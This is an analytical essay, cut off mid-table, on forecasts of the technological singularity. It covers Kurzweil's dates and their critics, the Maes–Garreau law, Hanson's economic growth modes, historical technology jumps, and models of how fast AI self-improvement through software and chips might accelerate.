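Kurzweil nevertheless wrote in 2024 that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity", and he kept both dates but changed his description of the event. He now defines it as people merging with AI by connecting their brains to computers in the cloud, which would expand their intelligence "millions-fold" by 2045. Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității* reports that he expects tiny robots to make the connection by entering the brain through its capillaries. If ten billion people each gained a million brains' worth of computing, the total would be 10³² calculations per second. That is a thousandth of what a single year's new computers were supposed to supply in the 2005 calculation.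 He has not used the millions-fold figure consistently, since *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as predicting a billionfold increase by the same date.

Other forecasters have moved towards Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI. He cites a 2018 survey in which AI experts expected it around 2060. By May 2022 the consensus on the forecasting website Metaculus was 2029. It later moved to as early as 2026, and Kurzweil joked that this put him "in the slow-timelines camp". According to ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026), he still held to both 2029 and 2045 in September 2026.

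### A curve without a knee

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil wrote that technological trends were just beginning to reach the "knee of the curve", the stage at which exponential growth becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive. He marked the bend with an arrow on a chart. In 2024 he wrote that the sharply steepening part had begun in the early 2020s.

A blog post called *singularity is near* (2005) objected that exponential curves do not have knees. Changing the graph's scale moves the apparent bend, which always seems to be near the right-hand edge, so people will always think it happened recently.

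No part of an exponential curve has a distinct shape that could mark it as the bend. If a quantity doubles every year, its value after t years is 2^t times its starting value. Moving the curve ten years earlier gives 2^(t+10), which equals 1,024 × 2^t. Shifting the curve sideways therefore has the same effect as multiplying its height, and changing the units on the vertical axis cancels that multiplication.

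On an ordinary chart that ends in 2005, with the 2005 value at the top, this quantity stays in the bottom eighth until 2002 and then rises steeply. On a similar chart that ends in 2024, it stays in the bottom eighth until 2021, and the whole rise before 2005 is too small to see. Kurzweil's two knees, one around 2005 and the other in the early 2020s, are about where these charts would put them. His double exponential steepens even on a chart that gives each doubling equal height, but gradually, so it has no obvious bend there either.

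In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) replies that an exponential does look the same everywhere, but becomes explosive once it reaches "transformative levels". When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three years, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network followed an identical curve from 10 million nodes to 80 million, again in three years, and this growth changed the world.

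This is a good answer, but it moves the turning point from the curve to its effects. In Kurzweil's parable of the lily pads, the pads double every few days, and the owner of the lake leaves for a holiday when they cover less than 1 per cent of it. Seven doublings later they cover all of it, and his fish are dead. The date of the disaster depends on the size of the lake, which nobody could learn from a graph of the lily pads. To predict the singularity this way, Kurzweil would need to know how much computing it takes to transform human life, and his figure of a billion is a guess at that amount.

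### Kelly, Modis and Hofstadter

Kurzweil wrote his 2006 reply to the writer Kevin Kelly, who had criticised a different chart from the 2005 book. That chart, "Countdown to Singularity", plots major events in the history of life and technology. Its horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and its vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step represents a tenfold change. The points fall close to a straight line, and the gaps between events get shorter towards the present.

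In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, Kelly noted that Kurzweil's chart stopped thirty years before the present. When the blogger Kevin Drum continued the line, the singularity appeared to be happening now. Kelly argued that Benjamin Franklin would have got the same result in 1800, as would anyone at almost any point in history. He called the singularity a phantom that appears whenever someone looks back along an exponential curve.

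Kelly's conclusion doesn't follow from the shape of the chart alone, because two people who use the same list of events get the same date, whenever they live. Suppose the great events of history happened in 8000 BC, AD 1000, 1900 and 1990. The gaps are about 9,000, 900 and 90 years, and if each gap continues to be a tenth of the one before, they shrink to nothing in 2000. Someone in 1950 would know of only the first three events, but would expect gaps of 90 years, 9 years and so on after 1900, which also shrink to nothing in 2000.

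Kelly is right if each generation makes its own list. Someone in 1950 would probably have included radio, aeroplanes and the atomic bomb, because recent events look important and nobody knows yet which ones later generations will forget. The gaps between listed events would then shrink towards 1950. Comparing lists drawn up in different centuries could show whether history is speeding up or people just remember recent events better.

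Kurzweil replied that Drum's extension was "utterly invalid". A logarithmic axis that counts back from the present runs from 1,000 years ago to 100, 10, 1 and a tenth of a year, but never reaches the present, so it cannot show 2045. He said that the chart was meant only to show acceleration, and that a forecaster may extend a straight line only when the time axis is linear. He also agreed with Kelly that growth is smooth and that the singularity is not a discrete event. Because 2045 comes from the trend in computing, Kelly's criticism does not affect the date, but the chart of historical events does not support it either.

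The physicist Theodore Modis argued that nothing in nature follows an exponential indefinitely and that a logistic curve fits real growth better. He thought a quantity on a logistic curve would grow only about another hundredfold after reaching Kurzweil's knee. If the knee was in 2005, computing per dollar has already exceeded that limit by a factor of more than a hundred. If it was in the early 2020s, growth at the current rate would reach the limit in about nine years, so computing should be levelling off by the early 2030s.

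Kurzweil had answered this kind of objection in 2001. He agreed that any single technology follows an S-curve, and expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019. But he argued that when one technology reaches its limit, another takes over. Computing had passed from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to come next. Those four transitions are a reason to expect a fifth, but they don't show that it will come on time. A five-year delay between technologies would push every later date back five years. Kurzweil also accepted that matter and energy set a final limit on computing, which he thought was more than a century away.

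Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, raised a doubt about the software when he wondered whether human brains might be too weak to understand themselves, as a giraffe's brain obviously is. Kurzweil quoted this in his 2005 book and answered that researchers had already modelled neurons and some regions of the brain, and that human intelligence was just above the threshold needed to improve itself. Kelly similarly worried that a mind might be clever enough to build another mind but not one much smarter than itself.

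Hofstadter's doubt matters less now because engineers have built capable AI systems by training neural networks, without first understanding the brain. Kurzweil wrote in his 2024 book that this approach lets people solve problems without understanding them. But in 2001 he had called copying the brain's design the most compelling way to get the software, and such copying has played little part in building these systems. If human-level AI arrives in 2029, as he predicted, he will still have been largely wrong about how it would happen.

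### Sixteen years of machine researchers

Kurzweil expects AI to be at or above human level throughout the sixteen years between his two dates. Yudkowsky's objection that superhuman designers would not keep to a human timetable therefore applies to Kurzweil's forecast.

Kurzweil's 2001 essay gives another reason to doubt the date of 2045. It imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster. If machines made the work of designing computers even ten times faster from 2030, and nothing else slowed progress, the fifteen years of progress expected between 2030 and 2045 would take eighteen months. Kurzweil's trend already reflects decades of using computers to design computers, which could explain some further acceleration, but a machine that replaces engineers would be a much bigger change than a tool that helps them. For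 2045 to be right, something else, such as the time needed to build factories or run experiments, would have to keep progress close to the old curve.

Yudkowsky also objected that such forecasts conflict with Vinge's strong claim of unknowability. Kurzweil made several. In 2001 he predicted that around 2059 one cent would buy as much computing power as the whole human race has, and that by the end of the century nonbiological intelligence would be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence.

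Kurzweil did not accept the strong claim. He wrote in 2001 that people have enough power of abstraction to make meaningful statements about life after the singularity, and that history would only appear to break, since mathematically there is "no discontinuity". By 2024 he was more cautious, and wrote that nobody can say with confidence what life will be like afterwards. That view is still compatible with forecasting computing power.

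### Dates and lifetimes

People have been giving dates for human-level AI since the field began. In 1950 Alan Turing thought that by 2000 machines could fool about 30 per cent of judges in the test now named after him. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine far more intelligent than any human would probably exist before the end of the century. Moravec's chart gave a date of 2028, and Vinge's range ends in 2030.

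Some critics suspect that forecasters choose dates that would let them escape death. Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, gave a talk in 1993 called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". She had collected public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers, and compared them with the year each predictor would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the years matched for every predictor, but Maes did not keep the data.

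Kelly named the idea in *The Maes-Garreau Point* after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed the same hope. His "Maes–Garreau law" holds that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's lifetime. About half of the singularity predictions that Kelly could find fit the law, assuming everyone would live to 100.

That result is weak evidence of wishful thinking. A 40-year-old who expects AI in twenty years satisfies Kelly's law without having thought about death. Maes's version is a better test, because it predicts dates near the end of the forecaster's life. Whether Kurzweil's date falls within his lifetime depends on the assumed lifespan. He was twelve in 1960, so he would be about 97 in 2045, which is within the lifespan Kelly assumes but well beyond Maes's seventy years. He also hopes to be alive then, and ma.hu reports that he expects medicine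 to add at least a year to life expectancy every year from the early 2030s.

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested the stronger version. They started from a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint when the predictor gave a range. For 55 of them, he and Sotala could estimate how long the predictor would live. Only 12 of the 55 dates, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

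AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* checked a version of the same data in another way. If everyone predicted that AI would arrive in the year they turned 80, a 30-year-old would predict a wait of fifty years and a 60-year-old a wait of twenty. In the data, the correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, practically zero. AI Impacts notes that the law might still hold for predictions of mind uploading, which Maes had studied, because uploading would save people from death more directly than human-level AI would.

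Armstrong and Sotala found more support for another old joke, that AI is always about twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 were for human-level AI in 16 to 25 years, as were 13 of the other 33. The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and the waits in them were distributed much like those in the rest.

Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly concluded that experts did no better than anyone else. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) found that they had apparently misread a column in their spreadsheet, and they agreed. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, and some people, including Kurzweil, Good and Moravec, were counted as both experts and non-experts.

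Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them. Researchers working on human-level AI put it 10 to 25 years away in 54 per cent of their predictions, futurists in 47 per cent, other AI researchers in 27 per cent, and everyone else in 13 per cent. Half of the predictions from that last group were for more than 75 years ahead. People who work on human-level AI may know more about it, or they may have chosen the work because they already expected it to succeed soon. The data don't distinguish between these explanations.

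Kurzweil first predicted human-level AI for 2029 in a book published in 1999, and he has not changed the date since. It was thirty years away then and is three years away now. His forecast can therefore be tested, unlike one whose date keeps moving so that it is always twenty years away.

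## Hanson's past turning points in economic growth

Robin Hanson, the economist who organised the 1998 debate, searched the historical record for times when growth had changed pace, whereas Kurzweil had to choose the level of computing power that would count as the turning point. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998), which he revised until 2000, Hanson argued that the world economy has grown at a steady percentage rate for long periods, which he called growth modes, and that the rate has changed only a few times.

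The table uses rounded figures from an article he wrote ten years later, IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*.

| Growth mode | Time for output to double | Growth per year | Doublings during the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 250,000 years | 0.0003% | 9 |
| Farming | 900 years | 0.08% | 7 |
| Industry | 15 years | 4.7% | 10 by 2008 |

Growth became about 250 times faster with farming and about 60 times faster again with industry. Hanson calls both changes singularities, but in his account nothing becomes infinite, and the world after the change may still be knowable. Once a new mode is established, the economy doubles at regular intervals again, and people can forecast its size by extending the trend. American growth, for example, has stayed near 2 per cent a year for 150 years, according to *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. But it is hard to foresee when the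 growth rate will change.

Hanson suggests that a faster-growing economy starts out as a small part of the old one. Growth in the whole economy can then speed up even though each part grows at a constant rate. Suppose an old sector produces 1,000 units a year and doubles every 900 years, while a new one produces 1 unit a year and doubles every 15 years. After 75 years, the new sector is 3 per cent of the total, and the whole economy grows by 0.2 per cent a year. After 150 years, the sectors are about equal, and growth is 2.3 per cent. After 225 years, it is 4.6 per cent.

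One version of Hanson's model simply adds the sectors' outputs together. To fit the data, it needs an extra mode between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years, which he found hard to interpret. In the version he preferred, total output is (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), where x and y are the outputs of the old and new sectors. This is ordinary addition when a is 1, and the transition is sharper when a is larger and very gradual when a is close to zero. The best-fitting value of a for the transition to farming was 2.4, which makes sense because farmers and hunters competed for land. For the transition to industry it was 0.094, perhaps because industry and farming complemented each other. In this version the industrial sector doubles every 6.3 years, but the whole economy was still doubling only every 15 years because the transition was not yet complete.

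### From past changes to a forecast

Hanson assumes that the next growth mode will resemble earlier ones in how much faster it grows and in how many doublings come before it. Because he had few cases, he added an earlier period, when the largest animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years.

In Hanson's preferred model, the doubling time fell by a factor of about 150 between brain growth and hunting, 250 between hunting and farming, and 140 between farming and industry. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these factors gives a next doubling time of 2.1, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow 67 million-fold in a year.

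Hanson estimates when the next growth mode will arrive by assuming that industry will last for as many doublings as an earlier mode did. World output doubled 8.9 times under hunting and 7.6 times under farming. It had already doubled more than nine times under industry, so the next mode would have arrived in 1996 by hunting's count or 1976 by farming's. Brain size doubled sixteen times, which gives 2072. Hanson also tried counting only the industrial sector's doublings after it overtakes the old economy, which the model puts in 2020. At 6.3 years per doubling, the next mode then arrives in 2067 by farming's count, 2075 by hunting's and 2120 by the count for brains.

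The version that simply adds the sectors gives dates of 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162, and doubling times from about 18 days to four years. Much of this spread comes from the extra mode, because growth sped up only fifteenfold when it began and fourfold when it ended. The forecast of about two weeks therefore looks precise only if we assume the extra mode isn't real.

Hanson's published forecasts moved around too. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message of June 1998, he expected a change within about 50 years, to a doubling time between one month and four years. Another of his papers from that month, listed in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*, used a model of investment and put the change about a century and a half away. By 2004, in a passage quoted by Econlib, he expected it within seventy years, with doubling in seven to sixteen days. In 2008 he said a week to a month.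 (Dividing fifteen years by his factors of 60 and 250 actually gives three weeks to three months. His range fits the 6.3-year figure instead.)

Hanson also became less confident. In May 2000 he found it "hard to escape the conclusion" that a dramatic change was likely within a century. In the final version that December, he wrote that the data "weakly suggests" one. The later wording is much better suited to a sample of two or three past turning points.

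Hanson argued in IEEE Spectrum that improving a single industry could not speed up the whole economy that much, because each industry is only a small part of it. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so he thought the most likely trigger for the next turning point was machines that could replace human workers. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI's abilities are exploding but expect growth of perhaps 4 to 5 per cent a year over the next 10 to 15 years, and consider 10 per cent extremely unlikely. Even Hanson's slowest forecast, in which the economy doubles every four years, means growth of 19 per cent a year. If Moll and Imas are right, his date of 2032 will be wrong, but his dates in the 2060s and 2070s could still hold.

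### Could anyone have dated the earlier changes?

Roodman writes that people hardly foresaw the agricultural and industrial revolutions. They had very little evidence to work from. At Hanson's estimated growth rate for foragers, a world population of four million would have grown by about 600 people in fifty years. A farming economy would have grown by 4 per cent in the same time, and one bad harvest could have made that growth hard to notice.

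Suppose a scholar in the farming era had known Hanson's figures for hunting. If the scholar had assumed that farming would last 8.9 doublings, as hunting had, they would have predicted that the next growth mode would begin in about AD 3200, some 1,200 years later than Hanson's date for industry. Their forecast of the new doubling time would have been much more accurate, at 3.7 to 6 years compared with 6.3 in Hanson's model.

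Hanson found the same pattern when he refitted his preferred model using only data up to 1900. The doubling time for industry hardly changed, but the date when industry overtook the old economy moved from 2020 to 2060. The model also predicted that output would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century, when it in fact grew 37-fold. The simpler version did well on this test, predicting 35-fold growth. But when fitted to the full data, it puts industry's takeover in 1903, so two models that fit the same record well give dates 117 years apart for a change that had already begun.

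The two changes are hard to date because neither happened quickly. In 2008 Hanson said that the move to farming took a few millennia and the move to industry a few centuries. His blog post *Testing My Growth Model* has growth speeding up from about 100,000 years ago until about 5,000 years ago, and again from 1600 to 1900. The first change therefore took 95,000 years and the second took 300, or about twelve generations. Each lasted between a third and a half of the economy's doubling time before the change. A third of the current doubling time of fifteen years is five years, which is close to the post's forecast that the next change will take less than five years, short enough for people to live through all of it.

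The growth of scientific journals may have been an early sign of industrial growth. The number of journals doubled about every fifteen years from 1750, when the world economy took about a century to double. Hanson tentatively suggests that this new way of spreading knowledge set the industrial mode apart. But he also notes that fast-growing activities almost always slow down before they can change the growth of the whole economy. People in 1750 therefore had little reason to expect journals to be different.

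Hanson's forecast of a next growth mode is hard to check for a similar reason. A reader of the blog post complained that "within a century or so" was not much of a prediction, because most people who heard it would die before it came true.

### The trouble with the ancient data

Hanson had to rely on estimates of early world output because nobody measured it at the time. He took most of his figures from the economic historian Brad De Long, who estimated income per person from population growth and combined it with guesses about population. For the period before 10,000 BC, Hanson used only two population figures, ten thousand people in 2,000,000 BC and half a million in 750,000 BC. The steady growth of the hunting era is largely an assumption, because the genetic research behind those two figures only failed to rule out exponential growth.

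Ben Garfinkel, who wrote *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, also looked into the later figures. He found that Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. De Long used the same estimates, so Hanson's figures for the farming era have the same weakness.

A calculation by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in the discussion below Garfinkel's essay, shows that a moderate error of this kind in one ancient figure can create or remove an apparent acceleration. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous ten thousand years would have multiplied it by 13,000. That is far too much, so growth must have sped up. But if the figure for AD 1 is wrong and population only doubled by 1500, the same rate would give a hundredfold increase over ten thousand years.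 That is much more plausible, so growth might have been steady.

The modern figures involve judgement too. A mailing-list message of March 2000 expressed alarm that De Long's series included a "somewhat arbitrary" factor of four for improvements in product quality since 1800. A factor of four is two doublings, about a fifth of the doublings Hanson counts for industry.

More recent growth also counts against Hanson's preferred model, which implies that output should have been doubling about every thirteen years by 2020. Roodman reports that it doubled once between 2000 and 2019. Adding quality improvements at De Long's rate would shorten that to about sixteen years, which is still longer than the model implies.

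### Steps or one smooth curve

Hanson's best-fitting hyperbola missed the data by 10 per cent on average and reached infinity in 2004. His own models missed by less than 2 per cent, but each has eight adjustable parameters and the hyperbola has only three. A model with more parameters will usually fit better, whether or not it is correct.

A hyperbola and Hanson's steps can both fit the data because the growth rate in his preferred model rose almost in proportion to output, as it does on a simple hyperbola. Output doubled 8.9 times under hunting, and the growth rate then doubled 7.9 times. Output doubled 7.6 times under farming, and the growth rate then doubled 7.2 times. A hyperbola can therefore run through the middle of the steps. Only good data from within each era could show whether growth was steady or gradually speeding up, and nobody has such data.

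Garfinkel favours some kind of step change because the three economies worked so differently. Foragers who moved around could not build up much property, and farmers depended on plants and animals for most of their energy. He thinks the rise of modern growth may have been a one-off event, which would give less reason to expect another. Christiano replied that a long list of differences makes a sudden change harder to explain, unless something made them all change together. He also thought that a few separate exponentials fit growth since 1500, the best-documented period, terribly. Garfinkel answered that even those data are poor, and that a transition lasting several centuries need not look like a sum of exponentials.

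In his comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman accepted that growth may have sped up in episodes. But he complained that people rarely say how large or systematic a curve's errors must be for them to reject it. Without such a rule, any curve could be said to fit the data, even the outline of the Manhattan skyline.

He also pointed out that Hanson's steps lead to a singularity if they continue. If each mode lasts for ten doublings and grows 150 times faster than the last, a mode that doubles every two weeks ends after twenty weeks. The next mode doubles about every two hours and ends within a day, and the one after that doubles in less than a minute. The remaining modes fit into a few more minutes, so output reaches infinity at a finite date, as a hyperbola does. Hanson thought it unreasonable to expect an endless series of modes, and he expected growth to reach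 physical limits within a few decades at most.

A third shape is possible. Productivity is the output an economy gets from given labour and capital. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) found that productivity rises by equal amounts, not equal percentages, and that the amounts became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) again found straight-line growth. Output can still grow exponentially if population and capital do, so these findings don't refute Hanson, but they put the turning points on different dates.

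### Jumps in past technologies

Two or three changes in the world economy are too few to give a useful base rate (how often something of the kind happens in general). Individual technologies offer many more cases. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) looked for sudden jumps in 38 trends, such as the length of bridges, the power of explosives and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Its researchers chose trends that they or others thought might contain a jump and for which they could find data.

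They measured each jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a machine's record output stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new machine reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals a hundred years of progress at the old rate, and five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. They counted jumps of more than ten years, and called those of a hundred years or more large. They called a jump robust if, judging by eye, the old trend was clear enough for the jump to stand out.

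*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports 88 jumps across 38 trends, of which 39 were large and 14 were both large and robust. Those 14 occurred in 12 of the trends and were caused by ten events, including the building of an Egyptian pyramid, the first two working telegraph cables across the Atlantic and the atomic bomb. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump equal to roughly seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate.

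On average, a trend had a 0.1 per cent chance per year of a large, robust jump, or about 3 per cent over thirty years. This is roughly an upper limit, because the researchers went looking for jumps. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere separately looked at 50 technologies and found big jumps in 12. He guessed that about 4 of them would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, and thought even that might be too high. That would be 8 per cent of his technologies, compared with 32 per cent of AI Impacts' trends. AI Impacts had earlier considered such jumps rare, and Grace wrote in 2020 that they were more common than she had thought, though still not that common.

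The result also depends on which curve one extends. Measured against a linear or exponential trend in ship size, the steamship *Great Eastern* of the 1850s was about 400 years ahead of its time. But the size of British warships had roughly followed a hyperbola that would reach infinity in the late 1860s, and measured against that curve, the ship was only 11 or 13 years early. Growth then stalled, and nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

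These rates apply to narrow measures, which matter less than they may seem to. The atomic bomb was a huge jump in explosive power per kilogram, but it was not clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion. Hanson had argued that the world economy should improve more smoothly than any single technology because it has so many parts, and that no particular invention had much effect on world growth between 1950 and 2003. The study's two AI trends, chess program strength and image recognition accuracy, contained no jump of even ten years.

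The study also found changes in the rate of progress, which are closer to Hanson's turning points. The rate changed fairly sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change came with a jump. For example, after high-temperature superconductors appeared in the 1980s, the record temperature rose about fourteen times as fast as before. Grace called this a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, a sudden jump is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

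Some jumps were predictable. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but this did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when one first flew across nonstop. It crossed about four times as fast as the best liners. Something similar happened in 1957 with the first intercontinental missile. A missile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean at all, and rockets had been improving faster than planes. Grace argues that someone watching both trends could have forecast the jump.

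## Good's self-improving machine and how fast it would change things

Hanson thought the next growth mode would most likely begin when machines could replace human workers. I. J. Good had already identified designing machines as the decisive kind of work. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better ones. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

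Good did not say how much better each machine would be, or how long it would take to design. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 per cent better, which designs one that is 5 per cent better, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine improves on its designer, yet none is more than about 21 per cent better than the first. There is also no explosion if each gain stays at 10 per cent but each design takes twice as long as the last. If the first design takes a year, ten designs take 1,023 years and produce a machine 2.6 times as good as the first.

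Good left out how hard each further improvement is, which Bostrom later called "recalcitrance". *Against the singularity hypothesis* explains that in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, intelligence grows at a rate equal to design effort divided by recalcitrance. Machines that design machines add to the effort, but progress speeds up only if effort grows faster than recalcitrance.

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed a model that assumes improvements never get harder. As Ord (2026) describes it in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, each doubling of computer speed also doubles the speed of the AI researchers who design the next computers, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the rest take one year, six months, three months and so on, and computer speed in the model becomes infinite after four years.

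### Doublings that get shorter or longer

A more realistic model needs a number for the difficulty. Let S be the quality of AI software. S doubles when the same computers can run twice as many equally good AI researchers, or when some other improvement is worth as much. Let R be all the research effort up to now. The returns to research, r, is the number of times S doubles when R doubles. If S and R both start at 1, this means

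S = R^r

Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed number of computers. The effort added each year is then proportional to the quality of the software, with k as a constant:

R′ = kS

The percentage growth rate of S is r times that of R, or r × kS/R. Since R equals S^(1/r), this becomes

S′/S = c × S^(1−1/r)

where c is r × k. If r is above 1, the exponent is positive, so growth speeds up as the software improves. If r is exactly 1, the exponent is zero and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, growth slows down. This is Sandberg's equation X′ = gX^φ again, with φ equal to 2 − 1/r.

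If r is 2, each doubling needs 1.41 times as much work as the one before, because ideas get harder to find. But each doubling also doubles the number of AI researchers, so if the first takes one year, the second takes 1.41/2, or 0.71 years. The third takes half a year, and the whole series adds up to about 3.4 years. If r is 0.8, each doubling needs 2.38 times as much work as the one before, so it takes longer even with twice as many researchers.

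| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for software to improve a thousandfold | Time until the formula reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | 18,000 years | never |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 years | never |
| 1 | 1 | 10 years | never |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 years | 9.2 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |

Small errors in r matter most when r is close to 1. If r is 1.2, the formula diverges after 9.2 years. If r is 1.1, it diverges after 16 years, and if r is 1, it never diverges, so the formula gives no turning point.

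Watching the process begin would not help much either. The first two doublings take 1.9 years when r is 1.2, which leads to infinity, and 2.2 years when r is 0.8, which leads to an endless slowdown. Nobody can measure software quality precisely enough to be confident about a difference of less than four months.

### Estimating the returns to research

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated r from the history of computer vision. Each time the number of researchers in that field doubled, the efficiency of training its software doubled about 1.4 times. They then made five adjustments to this estimate.

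| Reason for the adjustment | Estimate of r afterwards |
|---|---|
| None (computer vision) | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes AI more capable, not just cheaper | 2.8 |
| Software also improves after the main training, through fine-tuning and better prompts | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers would no longer get larger computers, on which new methods are easy to find | 1.7 |
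| Returns will probably have worsened by 2030 | 1.2 |

These adjustments rely heavily on judgement. For the first, small machine-learning experiments suggested multiplying r by 1.7, while studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. Davidson and Houlden chose 2. If they had chosen 1.7 and kept the other adjustments in proportion, their final estimate would have been 1.02, and with 2.5 it would have been 1.5. The example above would reach infinity in 74 years with an r of 1.02, and in less than five years with 1.5. They give a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6, and about a 60 per cent chance that progress speeds up at first.

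*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses newer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three subfields of AI. Their central values are between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 per cent ranges begin at 0.38, 0.73 and 1.07, so only one excludes values below 1.

The data are open to doubt for several reasons. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers, and the count depends on which neighbouring fields it includes. Computing power also grew rapidly in the years they studied, so some of the progress they attributed to researchers may have come from larger computers. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, most software progress might come from better data, and much of the measured gain might come from a few methods that work best at large scale. If so, r would be lower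 once the supply of computers stopped growing. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training, so they could be too low.

Even if r were known exactly, the speed would still depend on how much faster research goes when more researchers work at once. The example assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Davidson and Houlden think they would get in one another's way and compete for computers, so that doubling their number would raise the pace by only 23 per cent. If p is the number of times the pace doubles when the number of researchers doubles, each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r−1)) times as long as the one before. The example uses p = 1, while Davidson and Houlden's median is 0.3. At r = 1.2, their median means that each doubling takes 97 per cent as long as the one before, compared with 89 per cent in the example.

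Chan and colleagues' averages imply a p of 1.4, which means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of progress. Each doubling of software then takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast as today after about 17 months, and the formula gives an infinite pace two months later. With the same r but Davidson and Houlden's p of 0.3, reaching the tenfold pace would take six years.

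### How large the explosion might be

Davidson and Houlden also estimated how much progress a software explosion would bring before it ended. They imagined AI that could replace each researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company would then have 900 times as much research labour but no more computers for experiments. A simple formula gave a 15-fold speed-up in software progress, and surveys of AI researchers gave estimates from 10-fold to 28-fold. They settled on a lower median of 8-fold, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because earlier AI systems would already have made the easiest discoveries.

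They then assumed that software could improve by a factor of between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ before reaching its limits, and that r would fall steadily to zero on the way. In their simulations, there was about a 60 per cent chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that ten years of progress would. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and the first ChatGPT. Because they attribute half of recent progress to more computing power, software alone would have to make six years of its usual progress to match three years of overall progress.

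If every parameter takes its median value, there is a dramatic turning point, but nearly all the speedup comes from the initial replacement of the researchers. The machines' ability to keep improving their successors, which was Good's reason for expecting a turning point, contributes very little. The replacement cuts software's doubling time from three months to 11 days. The feedback loop shortens it to just under 10 days after eight doublings, but by then r has fallen below 1, and the doublings get longer again. The year contains about 26 doublings, fewer than the 32 it would contain if the initial pace after the replacement continued.

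The loop matters much more if r is higher and the limits are further away. Davidson and Houlden call the limits a massive remaining uncertainty. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson agreed that the range should be much wider, which would make really dramatic explosions more likely.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper by nine economists, also leaves open how long and how fast progress would accelerate. Two of them summarised it in a note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems. The economists saw several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, including shortages of data, computing power and experiments, but did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration, and described their parameter estimates as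 "very loose".

### Chips and factories

AI could also improve itself through better hardware. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI writes better AI software. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories.

| Feedback loop | Main delay | Chance that it speeds up by itself | Chance together with the loops above it | Room for improvement |
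|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months to train a new model | 50% | 50% | 10¹² times |
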